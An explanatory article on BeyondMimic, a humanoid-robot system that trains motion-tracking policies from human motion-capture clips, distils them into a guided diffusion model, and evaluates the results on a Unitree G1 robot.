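# How BeyondMimic combines learned humanoid motion skills to perform tasks absent from its training

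## What BeyondMimic does and the background it needs

BeyondMimic is a control system for humanoid robots from the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University. It turns recordings of human movement into skills that a physical robot can perform, and combines those skills to carry out tasks that were not part of the robot's training. The paper first appeared as a preprint in August 2025, followed by a rewritten version that November and a journal version in *Science Robotics* in 2026.

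In a simple demonstration from the August preprint, a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, walks to a target position while keeping clear of an obstacle. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained the model that controls the robot only on a selection of human walking recordings, and no part of that training rewarded the robot for reaching a place or avoiding an object. At run time they supplied two formulas. One scores how far the robot will be from the target, the other how close any part of its body will come to the obstacle, and the model's predictions shift towards movements that score well on both. A motion-capture system in the room, rather than the robot's own sensors, supplied the positions of the target and the obstacle, and it also helped to estimate the robot's position.

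The system works in three stages. First, simulated robots practise copying human motion clips until they can reproduce them without falling. The researchers then record how those robots behave and train a single generative model on the recordings, so that one network holds many skills. Finally, when the physical robot is operating, a user expresses a new goal as a cost function, a formula that scores how far a predicted movement falls short of the goal, and this steers the model's output without retraining. An "unseen task" here therefore means one with a new goal, though the movements it needs may well have been in the training data, as walking was in the obstacle example.

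### The robot and the recordings

The G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, has 29 degrees of freedom according to *nanoG1*, an open-source walking controller for the same robot. Each degree of freedom is one axis about which a motor can turn a joint. A controller must therefore choose 29 motor commands at once, many times a second, and a bad command to one ankle can make the robot fall.

Human movements are useful training data because people solve the same coordination problem all day. A human demonstration captures the coordination and timing behind natural movement, according to an NVIDIA (2026) post promoting the company's own conversion software. Motion capture records these movements by tracking a performer's body with cameras or worn sensors and reducing it to a moving skeleton. Liao and colleagues used two public collections, AMASS and LAFAN1. LAFAN1 contains 40 recordings of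 several minutes each, in broad categories such as walking, dancing, fighting, and falling and getting up. The training data for the later system totaled about 2.5 hours and ranged from walking and running to martial arts and cartwheels, according to 商傳媒's *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (2026), a Taiwanese press report.

However, a recording of a person does not fit the G1 robot, which is shorter than most adults and has different joint ranges and weight distribution. *Imitation learning for legged robot locomotion* (Mirza and Singh, 2025), a survey of 35 papers, treats abundance as the great advantage of human motion data and this mismatch as its main drawback. Retargeting software addresses the mismatch by adapting the recorded skeleton to the robot's proportions and joints. Retargeting does not always aim to copy each pose exactly. OmniRetarget, a method that won two best-paper awards at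 the ICRA robotics conference in 2026, preserves the relationships between the body, nearby objects and the terrain, as its lead author explains in IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*. Unitree had already retargeted LAFAN1 to its own robots.

Retargeting produces a reference motion, which is a human movement in a form that the robot can try to reproduce. It lists joint positions and velocities over time but no forces, and it does not guarantee that a robot following it will stay upright. Something else has to work out which motor commands will produce the movement on a machine with weight, friction and limited strength.

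### Policies, simulation and the gap to hardware

A policy does that job. It is a trained network that takes in sensor readings, such as joint angles, joint speeds and the rotation of the body, and produces motor commands many times a second. These are usually position commands for the joints, which lower-level controllers on the robot convert into torque. About three quarters of the papers in Mirza and Singh's survey use position commands. With them, the policy doesn't have to handle the details of motor behaviour, but it has less fine control of force.

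Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's network so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely. A humanoid falls in most of its first attempts, so it trains in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage and many copies of the robot can train side by side. Training has become very fast for one simple task, walking at a commanded speed and direction. The *nanoG1* policy learned this in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, without any human motion data. The project's first full walk had taken 6.1 hours of training.

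A tracking policy learns to make a robot reproduce a recorded reference motion while keeping its balance. The reward depends on how closely the simulated robot's body matches the recording at each moment.

A policy that works in simulation may still fail on a real robot. Liao and colleagues point out that simulated characters have idealised physics, unlimited motor power and perfect observations. A real G1 has motors that saturate and joints whose calibration is slightly off, and it has to estimate its position and speed from its sensors because it cannot measure them directly. Running a policy on a physical robot after training it only in simulation is called sim-to-real transfer. Engineers commonly prepare for it by varying the simulator during training, for instance the friction of the floor or the robot's centre of mass, so that the policy cannot depend on exact values. Too much variation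 is also a problem, and Liao and colleagues list over-randomisation among the faults of earlier systems, along with jitter and poor motion quality.

The gap is a practical obstacle across the field. Of the 35 papers that Mirza and Singh reviewed, eight report results only in simulation, and just eight report outdoor tests with a robot. Researchers call a result zero-shot when it needs no further training for the task or for the physical robot. BeyondMimic uses the term in both senses, since the G1 performs new tasks without retraining and the physical robot runs a model that learned entirely from simulated robots.

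### Diffusion models and guidance

A tracking policy can only follow the motion it has practised. BeyondMimic combines many skills in one model through distillation, which here means training that model on the recorded behaviour of several trained policies. The model is a diffusion model, the type of generative model that many image generators use.

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise in varying amounts to real examples, and a network learns to recover the clean originals. To generate a new sample, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise at each pass, until a plausible sample remains. In the August preprint, generation takes 20 denoising steps and about 20 milliseconds.

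BeyondMimic's samples are trajectories instead of pictures. A trajectory is a short sequence of future robot states and the actions that produce them. The model takes the last few moments of the robot's movement and generates a continuation up to a fixed horizon, which was 16 steps ahead in the August version. As the robot moves, the model keeps generating new continuations from the robot's current state.

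Diffusion suits this work partly because a diffusion model can produce any of several valid movements from the same pose, such as a step to the left or to the right. A network trained to output a single best movement tends towards the average of its examples, and the average of those two steps may be no step.

Denoising also allows steering, because the trajectory takes shape over many steps. At each step, the gradient of a cost function shows which small change to the partly denoised trajectory would lower the function's value, and guidance applies that change without retraining the model. The trajectories contain states as well as actions because a condition such as "be near the target" depends on where the robot is, which a list of joint commands does not specify.

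When a robot's network copies recorded behaviour, a small error takes the robot into a situation slightly unlike its training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. Roboticists say that a robot in such a situation is out of distribution. Mirza and Singh describe how these errors can compound into outright failure. Guidance can make this worse because, by design, it pushes trajectories away from what the model would have generated by itself.

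### The problem the authors set themselves

Human recordings are useful even though a policy can learn to walk in a minute, because rewards for many other skills are hard to design by hand. A reward for matching a commanded speed covers much of what walking needs, but a cartwheel and a dance step each need a different reward, and engineers must choose, weight and test the terms of each. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed rewards can produce robust walking, but they object that every task needs extensive design work, that the motion does not look natural, and that the approach does not scale to the range of skills a general-purpose robot would need. Naturalness is especially hard to put into a formula, and a robot that shuffles along with bent knees and rigid arms can still receive the full reward for speed.

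DeepMimic, published by Peng, Abbeel, Levine and van de Panne in 2018, offered a way round this and is the starting point for most later work on motion tracking. It represents a reference motion as a sequence of target poses q̂₀, q̂₁, …, q̂_T. At each time step t, the reward rises as the squared difference between the target pose q̂_t and the simulated character's actual pose q_t shrinks. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the character to maximise this reward. In Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman*, DeepMimic's creators write that minimising the pose error, with a couple of additional insights, "works surprisingly well". They trained characters in skills including locomotion, acrobatics, martial arts and dancing.

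This saves work because the reward stays the same when the recording changes. To teach a kick instead of a walk, the engineer swaps the clip, and the character also learns the movement's style from it. But DeepMimic's characters existed only in simulation, and each policy needed a clip to imitate.

Later groups applied the recipe to real robots, usually with restrictions. Some combined a few similar reference motions with a reward for a particular task, such as goalkeeping by a four-legged robot, which Liao and colleagues say produced a controller for one task in one style. ASAP, a humanoid system, uses data from the physical robot to correct the simulator, but it needs a separate correction for each motion. KungfuBot and HuB transferred well to hardware, but only for single short motions and with carefully hand-crafted randomisation. Systems that put many motions into one policy tended to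 lose quality or to stay with slower movements. This account comes from Liao and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system, and "quality" is partly a judgement of taste. The dependence on one motion or one task is easier to verify, since it follows from how those systems train.

Liao and colleagues concluded from this history that two things were missing. One was a tracking method that could reproduce a large and varied set of human motions on real hardware without losing their speed or style. The other was a way to distil the resulting skills into a model that can compose them for new tasks. Composing skills means performing them in sequence, blending them, and meeting several goals at once, as the G1 does when it heads for a target while avoiding an obstacle. Better tracking alone would not give the robot this ability, because a tracking policy needs a reference motion, and nobody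 has recorded a person walking to that particular spot around that particular obstacle.

*Evolution of humanoid locomotion control*, by Gu, Shi and colleagues, describes the field's move from classical model-based methods to reinforcement learning in large-scale simulation, and now to generative models. BeyondMimic follows this trend by using reinforcement learning to acquire its skills and a generative model to combine them. Koushil Sreenath is an author of both papers, so they are not entirely independent.

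### Authors and versions

The August 2025 preprint has six authors. Qiayuan Liao and Xiaoyu Huang of Berkeley and Takara Truong of Stanford contributed equally, and Guy Tevet of Stanford was the fourth author. Sreenath at Berkeley and C. Karen Liu at Stanford jointly supervised the work. Liao joined Sreenath's laboratory, Hybrid Robotics, as an undergraduate researcher and began a doctorate there in 2023. Truong, Tevet and Liu, of The Movement Lab at Stanford, have since written *HomeBody* with Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), which describes a system that lets a vision-language model use a G1's motor skills.

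The preprint appeared on 11 August 2025, with revisions on each of the next two days. The team released code alongside it, having promised in the August text to do so for the motion-tracking pipeline. The rewritten version followed on 13 November 2025 and added a seventh author, Yuman Gao, whom the team had thanked in the August acknowledgements for help with the experiments.

In the August version, the diffusion model had learned only walking, and Liao and colleagues named the difficulty of moving between distinct skills as a key limitation. The November version adds a latent, a compressed numerical code that a network learns to represent a motor command or a piece of behaviour. They report that, with this addition, a single model can switch between agile behaviours and combine them. They also add another unseen task, motion inpainting, in which the user fixes certain poses and the model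 fills in the movement between or around them.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the journal article, describes the latent version. Frontier, an index that scores new research, lists its date as 26 August 2026. Press coverage came in September, including a 商傳媒 summary of a Hackster.io report on the 13th. Results from the different texts are not interchangeable. The walk around the obstacle at the start of this section comes from the August 2025 model, and a single model that can also perform a cartwheel appeared only in the November rewrite.

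## Training the robot to imitate human motion clips

In BeyondMimic's first stage, Liao and colleagues train a separate tracking policy for each recording, which can last several minutes and contain many different movements. They use the same reward, rules and numerical settings for every recording. The main contribution of this stage is a recipe that works without tuning for each motion, which KungfuBot and HuB had needed. The recipe described below comes from the August 2025 preprint, in which Liao and colleagues tested only one component by removing it. Other groups have since tested several of the other components on similar trackers, and some have trained BeyondMimic's own tracker on movements that it could not learn.

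### Targets that move with the robot

BeyondMimic uses the joint positions and velocities of the reference motion to calculate the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of each "body", meaning a rigid part of the robot such as a shin or a forearm. The aim is to reproduce all these positions, orientations and velocities on the real robot.

Because the robot drifts, matching the recorded motion in room coordinates would penalise it even when its posture was perfect. After a push or a slip, it may stand 30 centimetres from its recorded position, and every hand, knee and foot would then count as 30 centimetres out of place. The policy could gain reward by making the robot lunge back to the recorded position, even if this spoiled the movement's style.

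Liao and colleagues therefore choose one anchor body, typically the robot's root or its torso, and attach the rest of the target to it. The anchor's own target stays exactly as recorded. For every other body, the software takes the recorded position relative to the recorded anchor, turns it about the vertical axis to match the robot's heading, and moves it horizontally to where the robot now is. The height stays as recorded. In symbols, the new origin is

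p_Δ = (x of the robot's anchor, y of the robot's anchor, z of the recorded anchor),

and the rotation R_Δ contains only the difference in yaw, which is the heading. The target velocities remain those of the recording.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recording has the right hand 40 centimetres in front of the torso and 1.1 metres above the floor, and that the robot has drifted 30 centimetres to the left and faces 10 degrees off course. The hand's target is then 40 centimetres in front of the robot's torso, along its actual heading, and still 1.1 metres up, so the drift doesn't count as an error in the hand's position. This works because a flat floor is the same everywhere and in every direction, so a dance step is just as feasible a little to the left. The target isn't adjusted for changes in height or tilt, because a robot that has sunk or leaned over is in a different physical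 situation.

Keeping the recorded height also discourages the robot from copying a jump's joint movements without leaving the ground. *MimicAgent* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, examines failed leaping and in-place rotation skills. When a reward mostly measures where the feet are relative to the robot's root, a robot that copies the joint movements without leaving its spot keeps 96.5 to 99.3% of the reward for perfect tracking. In BeyondMimic, a robot that stays on the ground during a jump loses reward for every body part because all of them are at the wrong height. The reward is less effective at discouraging incomplete spins because the targets turn with the robot. A robot that stops turning halfway loses reward mainly through the velocity terms, unless the engineer adds an optional reward for the anchor's position and orientation.

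The objective covers only a chosen subset of bodies, because many parts of a humanoid are so close together that tracking each one adds little. Using a subset is partly a design preference, since *OmniTrack* (2026) tracks all 31 bodies of the G1 in its general training stage.

### What the policy receives

The policy's input describes a single moment. It includes the recording's current joint positions and velocities, which only indicate how far the movement has progressed. The policy does not have to match those joint angles, since the reward measures the motion of body parts in space. The input also includes the anchor's tracking error, with three numbers for position and six for orientation. Because the recording has a fixed place in the room, this error gives the policy the information it needs to balance and correct its drift. The other inputs are the linear and angular velocity of the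 robot's root, the positions and velocities of its joints, and the policy's previous action. For the G1's 29 joints, the input totals 160 numbers.

Six of them depend on an estimate of the robot's position and linear speed. Engineers can train a policy without those six where the estimate is unreliable or drift does not matter.

Many controllers also receive past readings or a preview of the upcoming reference. BeyondMimic's tracker receives neither, and later evidence supports this decision. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar tracking system from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics. When they added 20 steps (0.4 seconds) of either history or future reference, training slowed down or failed to converge within the same budget. They caution that a different network architecture might make better use of the extra input. Evidence also supports BeyondMimic's use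 of reference velocities. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) compares variants of one tracking system on the G1 and finds that those given reference joint velocities tracked better.

During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the algorithm uses these estimates to evaluate the policy's actions. The critic never runs on the robot, so it can use information that only the simulator has. Liao and colleagues give it the pose of each body relative to the anchor, so it can calculate how far each body is from its target. Sleiman and colleagues tested the same principle by restricting their critic to the policy's inputs, which made its estimates noisier and the resulting policy weaker.

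### Soft joints and setpoints

For each joint j, the policy outputs a number a_j, which the software converts into a position command, or setpoint:

setpoint = q̄_j + α_j a_j.

Here q̄_j is a constant nominal angle for the joint and α_j is a scale. The joint's motor controller behaves like a spring and a damper. It applies a torque equal to k_p times the difference between the setpoint and the joint's actual angle, minus k_d times the joint's velocity. The gains, stiffness k_p and damping k_d, determine how firmly the joint follows the setpoint.

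Liao and colleagues calculate the gains from the properties of each motor:

k_p = Iω² and k_d = 2Iζω.

The reflected inertia I is the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. The natural frequency ω sets how quickly the joint would swing on its spring without damping. The damping ratio ζ sets how strongly the damper resists, and at ζ = 1 the joint returns as fast as it can without overshooting. BeyondMimic sets ω to 10 Hz (about 62.8 radians per second) and ζ to 2.

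A hypothetical joint with I = 0.01 kg·m² would have a stiffness of 0.01 × 62.8² ≈ 39.5 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 2 × 0.01 × 2 × 62.8 ≈ 2.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian.

The nominal damping ratio of 2 is high to compensate for a known underestimate of inertia, since the formula counts only the motor and ignores the limb that the motor has to move. If the limb brings the joint's true inertia to 0.04 kg·m², four times the assumed value, the same gains give a true damping ratio of 1 and a natural frequency of 5 Hz.

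Animators often give simulated characters much stiffer joints, which makes tracking precise and almost purely a matter of geometry. On a real robot, stiff joints amplify sensor errors. An angle error of 0.01 radians produces a stray torque of about 0.4 newton-metres in the example joint, and ten times as much at ten times the stiffness. A stiff leg also gives less when a foot strikes the ground, so more of the shock reaches the robot. Liao and colleagues also object that high gains hide information about torque. A soft joint lags behind its setpoint in proportion to its load, so the gap between the last command and the measured angle shows how much torque the motor is producing, but in a stiff joint this gap nearly vanishes.

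With soft joints, a setpoint in effect specifies a torque. The action scale is α_j = 0.25 τ_max / k_p, where τ_max is the largest torque the joint allows, so an action of 1 produces a quarter of the maximum torque when the joint is at rest at its nominal angle. If the example joint can deliver 40 newton-metres, α is about 0.25 radians. To get the full 40, the policy must place the setpoint about one radian from the joint's current angle, which may be beyond the angle the joint can physically reach. The software therefore does not clip setpoints to the joint limits.

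Tests on the G1 in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* support gains of this kind. Gains and action scales derived from the joints' mechanics limited torque peaks while tracking stayed accurate, and a stiffer variant oscillated more after a transition between movements. However, the same natural frequency does not suit every robot. In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026), the gains for a humanoid called Themis account for the limbs' inertia and use a natural frequency of only 1 to 2 Hz. Themis has motors with high inertia and low gear ratios, and higher frequencies can excite flexibility in them that the simulator leaves out.

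The value of I, the joint's inertia, needs a more serious correction. The G1's ankles and waist have parallel linkages, in which motors drive the joint through connecting rods, so the inertia at the joint depends on the geometry of the rods. Sleiman and colleagues trained two sets of G1 policies with the same gain rule, one with inertia values that accounted for the linkages and one without. The two sets looked alike in simulation. On the physical robot, the policies with corrected values performed a cartwheel, a table-tennis sequence and a climb down from a box, while the others failed at all three. The gain rule therefore needs accurate inertia values, and simulation alone may not reveal errors in them.

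Researchers agree less about the constant nominal angle. Sleiman and colleagues instead add the policy's output to the recording's current joint angles, so an output of zero already roughly follows the reference. In their simulations of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, removing this feature worsened results more than any other change they tried. In the G1 comparison, the feature improved joint and body tracking only modestly and did not consistently improve tracking of the robot's base. BeyondMimic evidently works without the feature, but using it may make learning easier.

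### The reward and the end of an attempt

The reward has four positive terms, for the position, rotation, linear velocity and angular velocity of the chosen bodies. For each quantity, the software squares every body's error and averages the squares to obtain ē. The term is then

r = exp(−ē / σ²),

where σ is a typical error for that quantity, which Liao and colleagues determined by experiment. With an invented σ of 0.3 metres, a position error of 10 centimetres on every body earns 0.89, an error of 30 centimetres earns 0.37, and an error of 60 centimetres earns 0.02. Each term therefore lies between 0 and 1, and one badly wrong quantity cannot swamp the others. The four terms count equally, so nobody has to decide whether a cartwheel needs more weight on rotation than a walk does.

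Liao and colleagues subtract only three penalties:

r_total = r_position + r_rotation + r_linear + r_angular − λ_l r_limit − λ_s r_smooth − λ_c r_contact.

The limit penalty discourages joints from approaching the ends of their range. The smoothness penalty discourages sharp changes between consecutive actions, which would make a real robot jitter. The contact penalty counts the bodies, other than end-effectors such as the feet, that press against another part of the robot with more than a set force. All three address problems that matter for hardware. Liao and colleagues kept the list short because each additional penalty would push the policy away from the recording.

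An episode, or single attempt, ends early if the anchor's height, pitch or roll strays too far from the reference, or if the height of an end-effector does. These conditions detect falls and errors such as a foot staying on the floor when it should be in the air. Horizontal drift and a wrong heading do not end an episode, which is consistent with the moving targets. The next episode begins at some point in the recording, with the simulated robot in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed, plus small random disturbances. Starting in the middle of a clip, an idea from DeepMimic, lets a policy practise the second minute of a dance before it has mastered the first.

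During training, Liao and colleagues randomise the friction of the ground, the position of the torso's centre of mass, and the robot's default joint angles. Shifting the default angles simulates joint sensors with slightly wrong zero points. They also disturb the simulated robot during episodes. They keep the list short to avoid the over-randomisation of earlier systems. Sleiman and colleagues also warn that too much variation makes policies overly cautious or overly aggressive.

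### Practising the hard seconds

A three-minute recording may contain two minutes of easy steps and a three-second cartwheel. If episodes are equally likely to start at any point in the recording, most of the training goes into steps that the policy has already mastered. Adaptive sampling starts more episodes where the policy fails. Before BeyondMimic, *Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot* introduced a version for four-legged robots, so that training would not neglect unusual movements, such as jumps, among many ordinary ones.

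Liao and colleagues divide the recording into one-second bins, so a three-minute clip has 180. For each bin s, the software counts how many episodes started there and how many of those failed. It smooths the failure rate with a moving average, written r̄_s, so that a few unlucky attempts do not suddenly redirect the training.

The cause of a fall usually lies a little before the fall itself. A robot that lands a jump badly probably took off badly, and practising only the landing would not help. The sampling rule therefore also gives each bin credit for failures in the bins that follow, with less credit the later they come:

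p_s ∝ r̄_s + γ r̄_{s+1} + γ² r̄_{s+2} + … + γ^{K−1} r̄_{s+K−1},

where γ is a decay rate below 1 and K is the number of bins in the sum. Finally, the rule mixes these probabilities with uniform sampling, p′_s = λ/S + (1 − λ)p_s, where S is the number of bins and λ is the uniform share. Without this last step the policy might stop practising the easy parts and forget them.

This rule can concentrate practice on a few bins. In a hypothetical case with γ = 0.8, K = 3 and λ = 0.1, half the episodes starting in bin 100 fail and no others do. Bin 100 then receives about 37% of all new episodes, bin 99 about 30% and bin 98 about 24%, while the other 177 bins share the remaining 10%. Under uniform sampling, each bin would receive about 0.6%. If the policy later learns bin 100 but still struggles in other bins, practice shifts toward those.

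Liao and colleagues tested the effect of removing this ingredient. They counted how many training iterations the policy needed before it could complete the whole motion in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training.

| Motion | Without adaptive sampling | With adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo celebration (short) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Swallow balance (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
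| Dance 1 (long) | Failed at the cartwheel | 8,000 |
| Dance 2 (long) | Failed at the spinning jump | 9,000 |
| Fight and sports (long) | Failed at a balance | 10,000 |

The failed runs had 30,000 iterations, at least three times as many as the successful ones needed. *Assisted exploration of difficult transitions in humanoid motion tracking* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) adopted BeyondMimic's training settings and collected 24 control steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots per iteration. At 50 steps a second, each iteration provides about 33 minutes of robot experience, so 10,000 iterations would provide about seven and a half months.

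The long clips are the stronger evidence because each failure occurred at an identifiable hard movement, as the explanation predicts. The test is still small, with one figure for each of five motions, and it measures whether the policy finishes the motion, not how accurately it follows it. Sleiman and colleagues provide some independent confirmation. Their sampler also divides recordings into bins and favours the difficult ones, and without it their multi-motion policy for Atlas succeeded less often in simulation. They call the sampler crucial for a 30-second table-tennis sequence on the G1.

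### Where extra practice is not enough

The tracking code is public in the whole_body_tracking repository on the GitHub page of HybridRobotics, the Berkeley laboratory, and BeyondMimic soon became a common baseline. The comparisons come from groups presenting rival methods, often on movements they selected for difficulty, so they are more useful for finding where the tracking method fails than for measuring its average quality.

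The sampling formula can waste practice on motion that no policy could perform. Retargeting sometimes produces a second or two of such motion, such as a foot passing through the floor. The failure rate there never falls, so in the invented example above, bin 100 and its neighbours would receive 90% of the practice indefinitely. Trackers from 2026 that learn from large collections have added safeguards. *M3imic* (2026) limits the sampling probability of segments with extremely high failure rates, and *OmniTrack* keeps each bin's probability between 0.75 and 100 times the uniform value. *X-WBC* (2026) caps the influence of failures at 50 times the average rate and removes any bin where 98% of attempts fail. All three still give more practice to segments that fail more often, and *M3imic* and *X-WBC* also keep the one-second bins.

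Fu and colleagues found that adaptive sampling can also make tracking less accurate. They trained BeyondMimic's tracker with and without it on a 37-second breakdance and on a Webster flip, a forward somersault from one leg. Adaptive sampling increased the error in body position by 40.1% on the breakdance and 9.0% on the flip. It also slightly reduced the share of breakdance frames completed before a failure. This is consistent with the August result, in which Liao and colleagues measured whether adaptive sampling helped the tracker get past the hardest moments of long clips. It did, but the tracker trained without it already completed about 98% of the breakdance frames, so there was little left to gain. Fu and colleagues suggest that the policy could not make use of the extra practice on hard segments and lost accuracy elsewhere.

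In *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), BeyondMimic's tracker got stuck at a reward of 7.8 on a 360-degree side flip. The paper attributes this to termination rules that ended each attempt too soon for the policy to discover anything better. A three-stage curriculum, which teaches the rough structure of the movement before requiring precision, reached 54.6. In a comparison of sampling rules on another clip, a sampler driven by tracking error kept restarting the robot in mid-air, in poses the policy could not yet handle, so episodes stayed short. BeyondMimic also gives sampling weight to the seconds before a failure, which should reduce this problem by moving some restarts to before the take-off, but the bin where failures occur still receives the most weight.

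Another remedy is to support the simulated robot temporarily during training. Sleiman and colleagues apply an artificial force and torque to its torso and reduce them as tracking improves. In their simulations, this mainly shortened training. A policy trained for 10 hours with the support performed about as well as one trained for 20 hours without it. The support made little difference for simple movements.

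Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by adding learned assistance to BeyondMimic's own tracker. They trained versions with and without assistance for 40,000 iterations on each motion. The assisted version had full support for the first 5,000 iterations, after which the support shrank whenever the failure rate in the worst segment fell below 5%. Neither version had assistance in the final tests. On a twisting jump, the baseline completed 57.84% of frames before failing, while the version trained with assistance completed 99.61%. Training with assistance reduced the error in body position by 8.6% to 37.8% on the four hardest motions. On a longer, easier dance, it reduced that error by 4.5% but increased the errors in joint angles and body orientation.

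The assistance did not work by itself. When Fu and colleagues removed the mechanisms that supported its withdrawal, the twisting-jump policy still relied on 91% of the original assistance at the end of training. Policies for three other motions completed the withdrawal, but their body-position errors were about 32 to 52% higher than the plain baseline's. One of the removed mechanisms adjusts the termination rules for each segment, loosening them where the policy often fails and tightening them as it improves. This agrees with the diagnosis in *KungfuAthleteBot* that a fixed limit can be too strict for the hardest second of a clip.

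Fu and colleagues also tested what the assisted policy had gained from help that had since been removed. They picked seven difficult moments in the breakdance and started both this policy and the baseline from states 0.25, 0.5 and 1 second before each one. These states came from the baseline's performances, the assisted policy's performances or the recording itself. Both policies reached the difficult moment more often from the assisted policy's states than from the baseline's. At half a second, the baseline also did better from the assisted policy's states than from the recording's. The recording is a human performance fitted to a robot's skeleton, so its exact pose and speed before a hard movement may be a poor starting point for the robot. BeyondMimic's training starts every episode close to a state from a recording of this kind.

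During one turn in the breakdance, the baseline rotated slightly and then stopped, while the policy trained with assistance completed the turn. Fu and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure to limited exploration. The rotating targets may also have contributed, since a robot that stops turning still has its hands and feet in the right places relative to its own heading.

Changing one training rule can also make another less reliable. In *Stubborn* (2026), a large tracking error ends an episode only with a certain probability, which gives the policy a chance to recover. This makes failure counts a less reliable sign of difficulty, so the system samples according to average tracking error instead. *MimicX* (2026) revises the training supervision according to how the policy executes the movement. It tracked tennis and football motions taken from video more accurately than a reproduction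 of BeyondMimic, which fell during the swing and the alternating leg movements that *MimicX* completed.

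## How faithfully the robot reproduced the motions

Liao and colleagues tested the tracking policies before combining any skills. They ran the policies in a second simulator and then on a physical G1. For the November 2025 version, they also asked viewers to judge the robot's walking and running. As in the test of adaptive sampling, most of the results show whether the robot completed a motion, not how closely it followed the recording or how human it looked.

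### Whole recordings in simulation

For the August preprint, Liao and colleagues picked 25 of the 40 LAFAN1 recordings at random, including at least one from every category. They ran each policy in MuJoCo, the second simulator. This is a common check before using a real robot, because a policy can come to depend on quirks of one simulator, such as how it calculates the force when a foot meets the floor.

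The policies completed all 25 recordings in full. At about three minutes each, that is roughly 75 minutes of movement, including sprints, turning jumps and crawling, and a fall at any point would have counted as a failure. The random choice also matters, since it kept the researchers from favouring recordings that suited their method. (The text gives the number as 25, but the accompanying list names a few more, all completed.)

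The result applies to LAFAN1, not to human movement in general. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the same tracker struggled with a harder motion, a twisting jump. The August preprint also gives no tracking error for these runs, in centimetres or degrees.

### Clips on the physical robot

The test area was too small for most of the full recordings, so Liao and colleagues ran 29 clips on the G1. They chose the clips for difficulty, favouring movements that were fast or involved a lot of ground contact. Twenty-five are excerpts from 14 LAFAN1 recordings, and the other four are short motions that earlier robot systems had performed.

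| Type of motion | Recordings used | Clips run on the G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4 | 8 |
| Dancing | 4 | 5 |
| Falling and getting up | 2 | 4 |
| Running | 2 | 3 |
| Jumping | 1 | 3 |
| Fighting and sports | 1 | 2 |
| Short motions from earlier systems | 4 | 4 |

One of the dance clips is a complete recording. The list gives both start and end times for 22 of the other excerpts, which add up to about 11 minutes. Thirteen of these last 20 seconds or less, while two dance excerpts of about two minutes each make up more than a third of the total. The hardware tests therefore show that the G1 can perform many hard passages from the recordings, but they provide much less evidence that it can keep going for three minutes, as the simulated robot did.

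The November version has a similar balance. Liao and colleagues trained on roughly 2.5 hours of motion and ran 30 clips from it on physical robots. 商傳媒 calls them representative, but the August clips, at least, were not.

Choosing hard clips makes the result more impressive in one respect, since a robot that can do two cartwheels in a row can probably also manage the steps around them. However, the August list includes no failed clips and doesn't give the number of attempts, although the text mentions occasional failures on hardware. Readers therefore can't work out how often a policy succeeds on the real robot.

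### Motions that earlier systems had performed

Liao and colleagues sort the motions they ran on the physical robot into four classes. The first two, short dynamic motions and balance poses, include motions from ASAP, KungfuBot and HuB, each of which needed special preparation for individual motions.

ASAP needed the most elaborate preparation. It first trains a tracking policy on movements taken from videos of people, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*. A second network then corrects the simulator for each motion, using data from the physical robot to learn how to adjust the robot's actions.

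In the November version of BeyondMimic, Liao and colleagues used the manufacturer's figures for the robot. They did no system identification, the process of measuring a real robot's physical properties and adjusting the simulator to match. The G1 still performed ASAP's best-known motion, Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration, as well as a side kick from KungfuBot.

In August, Liao and colleagues reported that the robot could repeat these short motions five times in a row, with an operator restarting the controller each time, and that neither stability nor tracking got worse. They contrast this with the earlier papers, which showed each motion once, but a single demonstration does not show that those robots would have failed a second attempt. Five successes are encouraging but do not establish high reliability. If attempts are independent, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed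 five times in a row about a third of the time.

The balance poses, standing on one leg and the Swallow Balance, came from HuB. In the Swallow Balance, the robot leans forward on one leg with the other stretched out behind it. The G1 completed both poses, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes had to recover its balance. Because the poses are meant to be held still, these recoveries visibly reduced fidelity, and HuB's extra tuning may still have provided some steadiness.

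Liao and colleagues showed that one recipe can perform motions for which other groups had built or tuned specialised systems. This supports their claim to have removed most of the work for each new motion. However, they did not run the three rival systems on their own G1 and measure the errors of all four, so the results do not show that BeyondMimic tracks any of these motions more accurately than the specialised system did.

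### Faster and more expressive motions

The third class is very dynamic motions. As of August 2025, Liao and colleagues knew of no published research that had shown these motions on a humanoid, except possibly Boston Dynamics' work with Atlas. The G1 hopped on one leg and on both, did two cartwheels in a row, sprinted out and back, and jumped forwards while spinning 180 and 360 degrees.

Spinning jumps are hard to track because a robot can do little to change its rotation in the air. It has to take off with nearly the right speed and spin, then land on a foot that is still moving. These jumps are also a good test of the transfer from simulation, since a small difference between the simulated and real motors at take-off becomes a large error by landing.

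Liao and colleagues stress that these moves are parts of recordings about three minutes long, rather than isolated tricks. In training, one policy did learn the jumps together with the rest of the recording, but the three jumping excerpts performed on the robot lasted 18, 10 and 21 seconds.

In the November version, Liao and colleagues add spin kicks, flip kicks and aerial cartwheels, in which the robot doesn't put its hands on the floor.

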